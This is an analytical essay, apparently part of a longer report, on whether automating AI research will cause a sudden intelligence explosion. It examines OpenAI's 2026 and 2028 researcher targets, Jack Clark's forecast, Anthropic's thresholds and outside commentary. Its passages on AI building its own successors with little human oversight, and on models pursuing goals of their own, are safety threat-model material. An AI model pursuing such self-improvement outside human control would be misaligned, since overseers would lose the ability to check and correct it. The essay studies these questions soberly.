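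*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is the nearest thing to a survey from these months. It is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. They came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and from universities including Berkeley, Princeton and Stanford. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees agreed that recursive improvement was possible but disagreed about when it might come and how to respond. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading laboratories.

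Twenty-five hand-picked people cannot represent a whole profession, and someone can call a development an urgent risk while thinking it fairly unlikely. Laboratory staff may differ from university researchers because they see unreleased systems and know better what those can do, or because they work among people who have staked their careers on rapid progress. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found experts similarly divided over whether automation would make AI progress accelerate or level off. It traced the division to different assumptions about how AI research works, and warned that new data might not settle it. For example, a researcher who thinks a shortage of good ideas limits progress and one who thinks a shortage of computing power does can draw opposite conclusions from the same rise in AI-written code.

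Seventeen of the 25 researchers interviewed expected companies or governments increasingly to keep AI with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. Davidson had described the incentive to do this two years earlier. A takeoff under these conditions could seem gradual to one laboratory's staff but sudden to everyone else, and world output would be among the last measures to show the change.

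## The targets developers set, June 2025 to May 2026

On 10 June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in his essay *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." His evidence was modest. Scientists had told OpenAI that AI made them two or three times as productive. He thought that perhaps the most significant use of AI was to speed up AI research itself, since progress would obviously be much faster if researchers could do ten years' work in a year, or in a month. He conceded that using AI this way was not the same as an AI rewriting its own code without people, and called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Fortune (2025) took him to mean that researchers were using AI to help them build better AI.

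Altman also described slower loops. Income from AI pays for more data centres, and robots might eventually build more robots, chip factories and data centres. He pictured all this as "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical when you look ahead and flat when you look back, and he expected people to find it impressive but manageable. In the terms of the old dispute, he was describing a slow takeoff. He shared Yudkowsky's view that AI research done by AI was especially important, but he did not expect it to cause a jump.

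Seven weeks later Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* of "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves" and called the improvement slow but undeniable. He gave no example of it and set no date for automating research, though he thought the rest of the decade would probably determine which path AI took.

### OpenAI's two dates

OpenAI became more specific on 28 October 2025, in a livestream about its new corporate structure and plans, transcribed as *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* (2025). Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, began by saying that current models could do tasks that take people about five hours. He expected this time horizon to keep rising quickly, partly because models could use far more computing power on each problem.

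Pachocki then said that OpenAI planned to have "quite capable AI research interns that can meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by September 2026, using a significant amount of compute. By March 2028 it wanted "a system capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects", which he also called a fully automated AI researcher. Altman was less definite, calling it "plausible" that OpenAI would have "sort of an intern-level AI research assistant" by the first date and "a legitimate AI researcher" by the second.

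Pachocki said the dates might be quite wrong, and Altman said that OpenAI had set goals before and "missed them miserably". In a recap on the social network X, quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, Altman wrote that the company might "totally fail". He also said it aimed to use hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that run AI. The Information called Pachocki's statement a "very specific prediction", although he had presented the dates as internal goals that OpenAI used to plan its work. Neither man gave a probability, and "plausible" could mean 20% or 80%, so nobody can use the outcome to judge how well calibrated OpenAI was.

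When a viewer asked when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, Altman said that the term had become "hugely overloaded" and that it was more useful to aim for an automated researcher by March 2028 and "define what that means". Pachocki added that people had at first thought of AGI as a single point with a before and an after, but that it had turned out to be "a bit more continuous than that". Altman still spoke of recursive self-improvement as yet to come. When asked about working with rivals, he imagined the whole world agreeing to study the matter carefully "before we hit a recursive self-improvement phase".

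An automated researcher is easier to test for than AGI, but OpenAI's wording left open, among other things, how much people would still direct the work. Pachocki said in the same session that he expected people to keep setting the high-level goals, so "fully automated" may mean that the system does everything after someone has chosen the goal. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met the intern target, it described the 2028 system as one that would work "under human supervision".

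The size of the projects was also unclear. In a March 2026 interview reported by The Decoder, Pachocki described the intern as a system that could take on tasks that would occupy a person for "a few days". By then the planned 2028 researcher had become a system of many agents that would work on problems in mathematics, physics, biology and chemistry. Six months before the first deadline, Pachocki still would not let the AI tools he had take charge of a complex design.

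The table gives a rough check on how ambitious the dates were. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* says that time horizons used to double every seven months and had recently been doubling about every four. The table applies both rates to Pachocki's figure of five hours in October 2025, counting eight hours to a working day.

| Target date | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
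|---|---|---|
| September 2026 (11 months later) | 15 hours, or about 2 working days | 34 hours, or about 4 working days |
| March 2028 (29 months later) | 88 hours, or about 2 working weeks | 760 hours, or about 19 working weeks |

"A few days" falls inside the range for September 2026, so OpenAI could reach the intern target by staying on trend. For 2028 the range is two weeks to more than four months of work, and OpenAI has not said where in that range a "larger" project falls. The calculation is crude because Pachocki illustrated his five-hour figure with programming contests, which have clear problems and answers a computer can check, and research often has neither.

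The targets also left open whether meeting them would speed up AI progress. In October 2025 Pachocki said that the intern would meaningfully accelerate OpenAI's researchers, but his description in March 2026 and OpenAI's definition that September cover only the tasks it can do. A system could meet the later definition even if researchers spent most of the time it saved checking its work. The effect on research speed matters more to the takeoff dispute than the tasks do, and neither target specifies how large that effect should be.

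### Jack Clark's forecast

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta set no comparable dates. The closest was a personal forecast by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. He meant an AI system that could plausibly build its own successor. He gave 30% for 2027, which implies about a 43% chance in 2028 if no such system appears by the end of 2027. If none appears by the end of 2028, he wrote, today's methods probably have a fundamental deficiency that people will have to fix. Because he said what would count against his forecast, it is easier to hold him to than OpenAI's "plausible".

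He called his view reluctant and said it came mainly from public information, much of it scores on standard tests.

| Test | What the AI has to do | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Fix reported faults in real software | About 2% (late 2023) | 93.9% (by May 2026) |
| CORE-Bench, hardest tasks | Rerun the code of a published paper and answer questions about the results | 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
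| MLE-bench | Build machine-learning systems for 75 past competitions | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |
| Anthropic's training-speed test | Make code that trains a small language model run faster | 2.9 times as fast (May 2025) | 52 times as fast (April 2026) |

A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code in the last test four times as fast. Clark also cited time horizons, which rose eight- to tenfold each year, from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024 and 6 hours in 2025. That growth is extremely fast but regular, and nothing in the series looks like a threshold.

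Scores like these don't measure invention, but Clark argued that AI research needs little of it. In his view, researchers occasionally have an idea such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but otherwise they repeatedly make systems bigger and fix what breaks. An AI without original ideas could therefore still improve itself, though more slowly. This is almost the opposite of Yudkowsky's AI that masters AI theory. It is closer to Hanson's thousands of small insights, except that Clark expects machines to supply them.

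Clark found only hints of originality in AI. Mathematicians had used a Google model on around 700 problems associated with Paul Erdős and got 13 solutions, one of which they considered mildly interesting. He also said that no AI had produced a more impressive insight in the ten years since AlphaGo's "move 37", which had surprised Go experts. In May 2026, he gave these as his reasons for not expecting full automation by 2027.

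Clark admitted that every benchmark has flaws and asked readers to look at the overall pattern. But in most of these tests someone else has set the goal and a computer can score the result, and combining the tests does not remove that shared flaw. One test on his list, PostTrainBench, has an unusually demanding human comparison. It asks an AI to train small models to do better on a given benchmark and compares the results with versions made by the laboratories' own researchers. The best AI systems scored 25 to 28%, against 51% for the human-made versions. Clark thought AI could automate perhaps all of AI *engineering*, but that it was not yet clear how much of AI *research* it could automate. His 60% estimate depends largely on research being automated too.

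His milestone would not settle the takeoff dispute either. A model might train its successor by following a known recipe, take as long as people do and produce only the usual improvement. That would complete the loop Good described in 1965 without speeding up AI progress.

### Anthropic's essay and its moving threshold

A month later Clark and a colleague, Marina Favaro, published the essay *When AI builds itself* on Anthropic's site. Scientific American dates it to 4 June 2026. A timeline in the essay ends with agents that build and train models themselves, dated "20XX?". Favaro and Clark wrote that full recursive self-improvement was "not inevitable" but might arrive sooner than most institutions were ready for.

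They supported this with the company's internal figures. In May 2026 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its main codebase, and in the second quarter a typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median guess was that AI let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because the evaluation group METR had found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

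Two experiments in the essay bear on whether AI can do the part of research that people still do. In one, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, and the computing cost about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

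The other experiment tested judgement. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether Claude's step was better than the researcher's. It preferred the step from the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and the step from the best model of April 2026 64% of the time. This shows that the models were improving, but not that they had better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred Claude's step only about 20% of the time.

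Favaro and Clark described three possible futures. In the first, which they thought unlikely, progress stalls. In the second, which they thought the evidence pointed to, AI does most of the work while people set directions and judge results. In the third, AI builds its successors alone, at a pace set by the supply of compute. The second is close to what Christiano called "boring automation", and they had already met one of its bottlenecks, because people could not review code as quickly as Claude wrote it. Even in the third, they expected clinical trials, elections and similar delays to set the pace of change for most people. Yudkowsky had made a similar point about regulation in 2021.

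Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), by contrast, treated automated research as a danger that should trigger precautions. The May 2025 version set a threshold at AI able to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. If a model reached it, Anthropic would have to tighten security and make a case that it had reduced the risks from a model pursuing goals of its own. A higher threshold covered AI that could dramatically accelerate progress. Neither threshold had a date, because the policy specified only what the company would do if a model reached them.

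Anthropic's lower threshold resembles OpenAI's intern, so OpenAI was aiming for roughly the level of ability that Anthropic treated as a warning. Anthropic's wording was stricter, however, because an entry-level researcher's whole job includes work that nobody has clearly defined, whereas OpenAI's later definition requires only well-defined tasks. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like.

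Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy, and the current version has no entry-level test. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as revised in July, the threshold is met if either models can replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation. The doubling refers to progress itself, not to researchers' productivity. If a normal year brings three times as much compute and algorithms three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold, and a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain. If compute still only triples, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one. Automation that speeds up only the software side therefore has to triple the pace of algorithmic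 progress to double the pace of overall progress.

Anthropic's threshold also excludes the case in which AI makes research much faster than it would otherwise be but other things slow it down by as much, so that the overall pace of progress stays constant. The company said that it wanted to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and had found this difficult to define. Of the tests that developers published in this period, this one comes closest to what the two camps disagreed about, because it depends on whether progress speeds up and is likely to keep speeding up.

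### Google DeepMind and the newer companies

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave dates for AGI but none for automated research. According to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he said in May 2026 that he still broadly expected AGI around 2030, with 2029 now a possibility. He said that all the leading laboratories were "quite focused" on self-improvement, but that so far they had only "soft self-improvement", meaning coding agents that make engineers much more productive. In August 2026, The Next Web wrote that executives "imply" a timeline of roughly 2027 to 2028, but an implied timeline is hard to hold anyone to. Clark considered DeepMind the most cautious of the three leading developers and quoted its position that people should automate alignment research "when feasible".

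Clark also mentioned two start-ups. Recursive Superintelligence had just raised $500 million to automate AI research, and Mirendil wanted to build systems that excel at AI research. He reported no deadline for either.

### Intention, expectation and achievement

A target can show what a company intends, what it expects and, once the date has passed, what it has achieved. The expectations and achievements are evidence about how AI behaves, but the intentions are not, because OpenAI would want an automated researcher whether Yudkowsky or Christiano was right about takeoff speed. Engelbart had a similar ambition and still lost his team.

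Setting a target attracts money, which makes success more likely. At the October livestream Altman put OpenAI's commitments to computing infrastructure at about $1.4 trillion over many years. Clark counted the industry's stated goals as a reason to expect at least some progress towards automation, which seems fair. But spending on this scale is not evidence for or against a jump in ability once the system works.

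Clark's 60% is useful evidence because he is well informed and gave a number, even though his company benefits if people believe him. OpenAI's dates are weaker evidence of what it expected, because a company may set a deadline to motivate its staff while privately expecting to miss it.

Meeting a target is the strongest evidence, provided that the test is clear and the two camps predicted different results. They did not differ much over whether AI would someday handle research tasks lasting a few days, so the pace of progress afterwards matters more. If OpenAI has its automated researcher in March 2028 but AI then keeps improving at the same rate as before, the company will have met its target without the jump Yudkowsky predicted.

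## How each side read the targets, October 2025 to August 2026

Most of the people who commented on OpenAI's dates over the next ten months were journalists, policy writers and AI researchers who had not taken part in the original dispute. No public comment on the targets by Yudkowsky, Christiano or Hanson has come to light.

### The case for vindication

The case for vindication begins with how much more seriously people had come to take recursive self-improvement. In March 2026 Shakeel Hashim wrote in Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* that the subject still drew jokes about Skynet, from the *Terminator* films, in Washington and Westminster, but made AI researchers in San Francisco sombre. OpenAI now had a schedule for an idea Yudkowsky had once defended on a blog. Hashim quoted Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, as saying that recursive self-improvement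 "in the broadest sense" was already happening.

Hashim also gave reasons for doubt. OpenAI's best model solved only 8% of the tasks in a test based on problems that had held up the company's own research and engineering. Cotra, who had by then joined METR, put a 10% chance on the full automation of AI research by the end of 2026. Hashim noted that experts disagreed widely about how much this would speed up progress. Yet he ended by confidently predicting that there will be no time to think once a takeoff starts. That is the fast-takeoff view, and his evidence does not establish it. He showed that companies wanted to automate their research and had started to do so, which Christiano had also expected.

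*The Gentle Singularity; The Fast Takeoff*, a January 2026 essay by the blogger prinz (2026), made a more detailed case. It argued that Altman meant something specific when he wrote that "the takeoff has started", a remark most readers had taken as a comment on how quickly AI was improving. OpenAI had released its coding agent, Codex, less than a month before Altman wrote, and prinz considered it the first step in a programme to automate AI research. The essay dates the programme to about March 2025. OpenAI added self-improvement to its list of tracked risks the following month, and the 2028 deadline would fall exactly three years after a March 2025 start, with the intern due halfway through.

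The dating is doubtful, because prinz also quotes Pachocki saying that OpenAI's research had aimed at an automated researcher "for a couple years now". But that quotation supports the essay's larger point that the targets described work already under way.

The essay also shows how modest the first target was. Lukasz Kaiser of OpenAI described the intern as a system that could take a researcher's fairly clear idea and make it run fast on eight machines, or a hundred. At Anthropic, two of 18 employees surveyed about Claude Opus 4.5 called it a nearly complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with significant caveats.

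This is good evidence that AI companies had come to see AI research done by AI as the decisive loop, which was the first of the five predictions. Anyone who had dismissed the idea as science fiction was wrong about what serious companies would attempt. But it provides little evidence about the prediction of a jump, since Kaiser's intern is a long way from the AI theorist that Yudkowsky imagined in 2008.

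### A growing workforce

In February 2026, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, gave the fullest account of the targets as part of a continuous process. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published in Hyperdimensional, he described automation as a growing workforce. Each leading laboratory employed a few thousand people, and he expected agents to raise its effective staff to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands within a year or two. He thought this was unlikely to happen in one recognisable event and was, in an important sense, already happening. Ball wrote that OpenAI planned to have hundreds of thousands of automated interns by its first deadline, but Altman had spoken of hundreds of thousands of GPUs, and the number of agents they could run depends on the model.

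Ball was unsure how much the automated researchers would achieve. He imagined a laboratory with 1,000 technical staff, of whom 800 look for small improvements to existing methods and 200 explore new ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said that each year such improvements let a laboratory get about four times as much from the same computing power. Ball sketched several ways automation might change that figure.

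Ball's figures understate how hard it is to speed up progress, because efficiency gains multiply. At the ordinary rate of fourfold a year, two years give a sixteenfold gain. An eightfold gain is therefore a year and a half of ordinary progress, although Ball describes it as double the rate. The last column of the table converts the gains into years of ordinary progress.

| What automated researchers achieve | Efficiency gain in one year | Equivalent in ordinary years |
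|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 4-fold | 1 |
| A fifth more | 4.8-fold | 1.1 |
| Twice as much | 8-fold | 1.5 |
| Ten times as much, with ten times the researchers | 40-fold | 2.7 |

Ball considered the last row unlikely, since human researchers may already have found most of the practical gains. Even that row gives less than three years' worth of algorithmic progress in one year. He was less willing to guess what the other 200 researchers would do with a large number of assistants. New methods might need data that automated researchers cannot collect from inside a data centre, such as recordings of physical work for training robots. Someone would also have to decide which ideas got computing time, and Ball expected office politics to be much harder to automate than coding.

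He predicted at least a step change in the pace of AI progress in 2026, partly because enormous new data centres would open just as automated researchers arrived. That timing makes his forecast hard to check, because if AI does improve unusually fast, an outsider cannot easily tell how much of the improvement is due to automation.

Ball also warned that the public might miss a real acceleration, just as a bystander who sees one sports car pass at 200 miles an hour and another at 300 might notice only that both are very fast. On the day he published, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and said the model had helped build itself. According to the announcement, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026), many OpenAI researchers and engineers felt their jobs had changed fundamentally in two months. Such a change can feel sudden even if the tools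 improved steadily, because a tool may become worth relying on only once its error rate falls low enough.

Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, wrote in AI Prospects' *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* that the older vision of recursive self-improvement had captured something essential but misunderstood the mechanism. He described thousands of tools that each make research a little easier, rather than a single mind improving itself. By this account, Yudkowsky was right about the feedback loop, and the gradual camp was right about nearly everything else.

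OpenAI's schedule seems to favour the continuous reading, since it puts a mediocre automated researcher eighteen months before a good one, the order Christiano had argued for. A staged plan shows that its makers do not expect to succeed in a single step, but one of the steps could still be far bigger than the rest. The Manhattan Project had a working reactor in December 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945, and the bomb was still a leap in destructive power.

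OpenAI's account of the second stage became more gradual during 2026. In a blog post covered in The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*, Altman and Pachocki wrote that by March 2028 AI systems might do "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research "in tandem with our own researchers". They still listed an automated AI researcher among the company's three main goals, and they expected AI research done by AI to determine the pace of progress within a few years. The Decoder left open whether the change had technical or social reasons. Because people would still be part of the process, a company could meet this softer target without reaching the point at which Yudkowsky expected runaway progress.

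### Compute and the efficiency of brains

In May 2026, a poster on X wrote that the world was now in a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition, and that people mistook this for evidence against any takeoff. That month, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argued that a shortage of compute would limit the speed of takeoff. Nate Soares agreed that the shortage might delay a sudden jump, but replied that AI could design far more efficient minds, since training a leading model takes about 500 million watts and a human brain runs on about 20.

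The ratio between those figures is 25 million, but it overstates the possible gain because both are rates of energy use, and a brain takes much longer to learn. If a training run lasts three months and a person takes twenty years to grow up, the run uses about 300,000 times as much energy. A company can also copy a trained model any number of times, whereas every brain has to learn from scratch. Better algorithms cannot close the part of the remaining gap that is due to hardware.

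Even so, the brain shows that a mind can learn using far less energy than today's methods need, which is a serious objection to treating present compute requirements as fixed. Whether it supports a jump depends on how the savings arrive. At Amodei's rate of fourfold a year, algorithms would take about nine years to become 300,000 times as efficient. If automation made research five times as fast, they would take less than two. Efficiency would rise continuously in either case. Soares's argument requires a few discoveries to provide most of the gain at once, as Byrnes had also argued, while Christiano had predicted in 2022 that no single idea would improve efficiency as much as a hundredfold. Researchers also have to test efficient designs, and the tests use the scarce compute that Ó hÉigeartaigh had in mind.

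Greenblatt estimated the speed-up in a debate with the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, published as the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*. He expected AI research to be fully automated around 2030 or 2031, two or three years after OpenAI's date. His middle guess was that automation would then bring four or five years of AI progress in one year. For scale, he pointed out that GPT-4 and Claude Mythos 5 were little more than three years apart.

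Compute would not have time to grow much in that year, so algorithms would have to make up for it. Greenblatt thought that today's methods could train a model somewhat better than GPT-4 with only as much compute as GPT-3 needed in 2020. Six or seven years of better algorithms had therefore produced about as much improvement as three years of overall progress. From this he estimated that five years of AI progress would need roughly eight years of algorithmic progress. At Amodei's rate, that is a gain of about 65,000-fold in one year, while Ball's most extreme case was 40-fold. Greenblatt and Ball both expected AI to automate research, and neither relied on a single dramatic event, but they disagreed enormously about the effects of that automation.

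Patel objected that if research responds so strongly to intelligence, the many clever people trying to build reasoning models in 2022 should have succeeded sooner. Greenblatt answered that they probably could have got interesting results from a model as old as GPT-3. He said that bugs, poorly chosen settings and a lack of practical intuition had held them back, and that large amounts of compute had helped to cover up such mistakes. He called machine learning a shallow field compared with mathematics, with few ideas that take long to understand.

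Greenblatt expected a very fast takeoff but rejected the reason Yudkowsky gave for one in 2008. He thought AI researchers would need good taste in experiments much more than a deep theory of intelligence. He thought the hardest part to automate would be decisions about very large training runs, which a company can attempt only a few times.

Chief scientists and co-founders at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the signatories of a statement that Clark reprinted in his newsletter. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that it was hard to predict how much this would accelerate progress.

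### Expert at AI research and little else

Greenblatt expected years of extra AI progress to produce AI that was better at almost everything. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) denied that this follows. Reed accepted that AI might fully automate AI research, but argued that an isolated data centre of such systems would not soon learn to cure Alzheimer's disease or run a large company. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. AI that improves itself against tests would get better at the tests and appear to approach superintelligence.

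Reed's argument starts from the view that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that no single general ability improves all its other skills. One of his examples is Mechanize, a company that builds practice tasks for AI. By its account, an engineer spends about a week on each task to fix one observed weakness in a leading model. Reed suggests that companies would not need to buy such narrow tasks if general ability were growing by itself.

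Reed then argues that for most work, the material a model would need for practice does not exist. Programmers left behind the code itself, so a model that learns to predict code is learning to program, but negotiators and generals left behind mostly descriptions of what they did. He compares training on these to teaching a chess program with commentary on games but no games. He says better learning methods would not help, because even a very good learner cannot learn from data that nobody has recorded.

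Reed makes two arguments against relying on simulation to get round this. The first is that researchers inside a data centre could not tell whether their simulations were any good. He cites a finding that human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on SWE-bench, a test of software repairs. The second argument, which he calls more speculative, comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Some information, such as what customers will pay for, comes into existence only when people make choices in a real market, so no simulator can reproduce it beforehand.

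Patel raised much the same worry with Greenblatt, who proposed training AI on a huge variety of tasks that require it to figure out and adapt to unfamiliar situations. The skill of learning quickly might then carry over to a chip factory or a negotiation that the AI had never seen. Greenblatt said a current model can understand a large body of unfamiliar code in an hour about as well as a person can in a few weeks, though not as well as someone who has worked on it for two years. He said models had improved a great deal since GPT-4 at almost every kind of mental work he could think of, including work that is difficult to grade.

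Reed had anticipated part of this answer. He doubted that AI could perfect a method for learning on the job without a variety of real jobs to test it on. Still, Greenblatt's evidence of broad improvement counts against the strongest version of Reed's claim, that skills hardly transfer. Reed is more convincing about tasks where feedback is slow and depends on what other people want. He also admitted that his view of the data was partly a guess, and he didn't estimate how long collecting it would take. The delay might be short if companies deploy their systems across the economy.

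Reed's argument supports an old prediction of Christiano's for a new reason. Christiano expected AI to transform the economy before superintelligence arrived because weaker AI is easier to build and already useful. Reed thinks AI must spread through the economy first because it can learn most things only there. On Reed's account, OpenAI could reach its 2028 target and still be far from superintelligence.

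### How far the targets should change anyone's mind

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows why the same announcement could encourage both camps. Suppose the chance that a leading company would set targets like OpenAI's by the mid-2020s was 90% on the fast view, 80% on the continuous view, and 20% on the sceptical view that automated AI research was a fantasy. Bayes' rule multiplies the weight on each view by the probability of what happened on that view, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%.

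| View | Chance it gave to such targets | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 90% | 33% | 47% |
| Continuous takeoff | 80% | 33% | 42% |
| Sceptical | 20% | 33% | 11% |

The evidence favours the fast view over the sceptical view by 4.5 to 1, and the continuous view over the sceptical view by 4 to 1. It favours the fast view over the continuous view by 90 to 80, or 1.125 to 1. Someone who began undecided between those two would move from 50% to about 53% for the fast view. Reaching odds of ten to one would take twenty independent pieces of evidence this weak, and similar plans at rival companies would hardly be independent, because rivals copy one another.

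Even the fast view's slight advantage depends on which version of that view is used. In 2021 Yudkowsky had not expected the full automation of AI research before the end of the world, and had thought huge spending on it at one company unlikely. If his version gave OpenAI's targets a 60% chance, the evidence would favour the continuous view by four to three. The 20% is also questionable. Reed doubts that automated research will lead quickly to superintelligence, but he had no reason to doubt that companies would try it, so the targets don't count against his view.

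The two men differed more clearly in a 2021 forecast. Christiano gave an 8% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. AI systems did so in July 2025, which favours Yudkowsky by about two to one. But the forecast was about how soon AI would be good at mathematics, and someone can expect that to happen early without expecting AI to improve in jumps.

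### Whether either side moved the goalposts

People on each side accused the other of changing its predictions to fit events. Yudkowsky did loosen his published definition, but too early for it to be a response to the targets. In the 2008 debate, he wrote that by "fast" he meant weeks or hours, as opposed to years or decades. By 2021, four years before OpenAI's announcement, he allowed that the passage to superhuman AI might take a couple of years. His 2025 concession about AI's slow progress through the human range also came before the announcement, and he made it openly.

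The poster on X misapplied Christiano's output test, which has not changed since 2018. Neither of the doublings the test compares had happened by May 2026, so nobody could yet say that the world was in a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition. The poster was right, though, that gradual progress is not evidence against takeoff.

The meaning of "takeoff" shifted, mostly among people who had taken no part in the original debate. In that debate, takeoff began when AI reached roughly human-level ability. Altman said in 2025 that it had already started, and Clark wrote in May 2026 that "the takeoff towards fully automated AI R&D is happening", which puts the start before AI can do the research alone. If takeoff began with coding agents in 2025, even an intelligence explosion that lasted a few weeks in 2028 would come at the end of a three-year takeoff, and the gradual side would seem to have won.

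The meaning of "recursive self-improvement" varied similarly. Hubinger's broadest sense covers a model that writes much of its successor's code. Yang, a sceptic quoted in Der Spiegel (2026), thought a truly self-improving system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence, and would work out the rest. People still choose which part of the code AI should improve, and they have to check the results. The fast camp's favourite mechanism had arrived by 2026 under Hubinger's broadest definition, but not under Yang's.

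Christiano had written that a slower takeoff means faster progress, because weaker AI would affect the world sooner. Yudkowsky (2021) called this wording disingenuous. He objected that people who expected a slow takeoff usually also expected large effects to come later, counting from 2021, and that the effects would come "sooner" only relative to the arrival of superintelligence. His objection was reasonable, since arguments about who was right often confuse how soon AI becomes powerful with how suddenly, and early progress can make the fast side look right about both.

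Soares's reply on X has a different weakness, which is that it makes his prediction very hard to prove wrong. He gives no date for the jump and grants that limited compute may delay it, so further steady progress no longer counts against him. He had not changed his prediction, though, and in 2022 he had declined to forecast the next few years at all.

Some forecasters publicly changed their forecasts. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved his group's forecasts earlier and planned to revise them every quarter. Anthropic had told the US government in March 2025 that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt explained why he was sceptical of this prediction. He later admitted, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify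 SWE tasks*, that the models of early 2026 had exceeded his expectations. He had seen AI complete programming tasks that would take people months or years, when the results were easy to check.

Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, wanted to drop the terms "fast" and "slow" takeoff, which he called unclear in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*. He also called Christiano's output test arbitrary. He preferred to forecast particular milestones, such as the automation of all AI research, and the time between them. One commenter defended the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress as one of the main cruxes of the past decade, and warned that a list of dates would replace arguments about causes with shallow forecasting.

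The warning is reasonable, but the time between two milestones can test a theory about causes. Greenblatt expects AI to outperform people at every job within about a year of automating AI research. If Reed is right, it will take much longer, because AI will first have to practise those jobs.

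## The research intern target is met, and what outside tests show, July to December 2026

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first of its two targets. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI said it had reached this goal "according to our measurements" but did not say what result would have counted as failure. Most of the post describes how OpenAI's researchers use AI agents, and its figures on that use give the best public picture of what the intern does.

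### What OpenAI counted

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. OpenAI calculated this by adding up the time its coding agents spent running and converting it into eight-hour days. Before June, the agents' total had been smaller than the humans'. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported in Fortune that the agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day people worked. But OpenAI had measured running time, not output, so the total includes time agents spent on work that failed.

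In *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?*, Tunguz (2026) offered a more mundane explanation, comparing the agents to a factory that runs several shifts. The arithmetic supports this explanation, because 3.1 eight-hour days come to about 25 hours. OpenAI would therefore get the same figure if each researcher kept roughly one agent running day and night.

OpenAI also reported how much computing the agents used, valued at the prices it charges outside customers. The median researcher used more than $600 worth a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Kahn attributed the gap to a few enthusiasts who are comfortable running many agents at once. Differences in their jobs may explain part of it, because OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. The company did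 not say whether the heaviest users produced better research.

The median member of OpenAI's research organisation was getting 124 times as much text and code out of agents as in December 2025, according to figures 龙玥 (Long Yue) took from OpenAI's charts for *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. That is about seven doublings in roughly eight months, and no published measure of AI ability rose nearly as steeply. Usage can grow this fast while ability improves at a steady rate.

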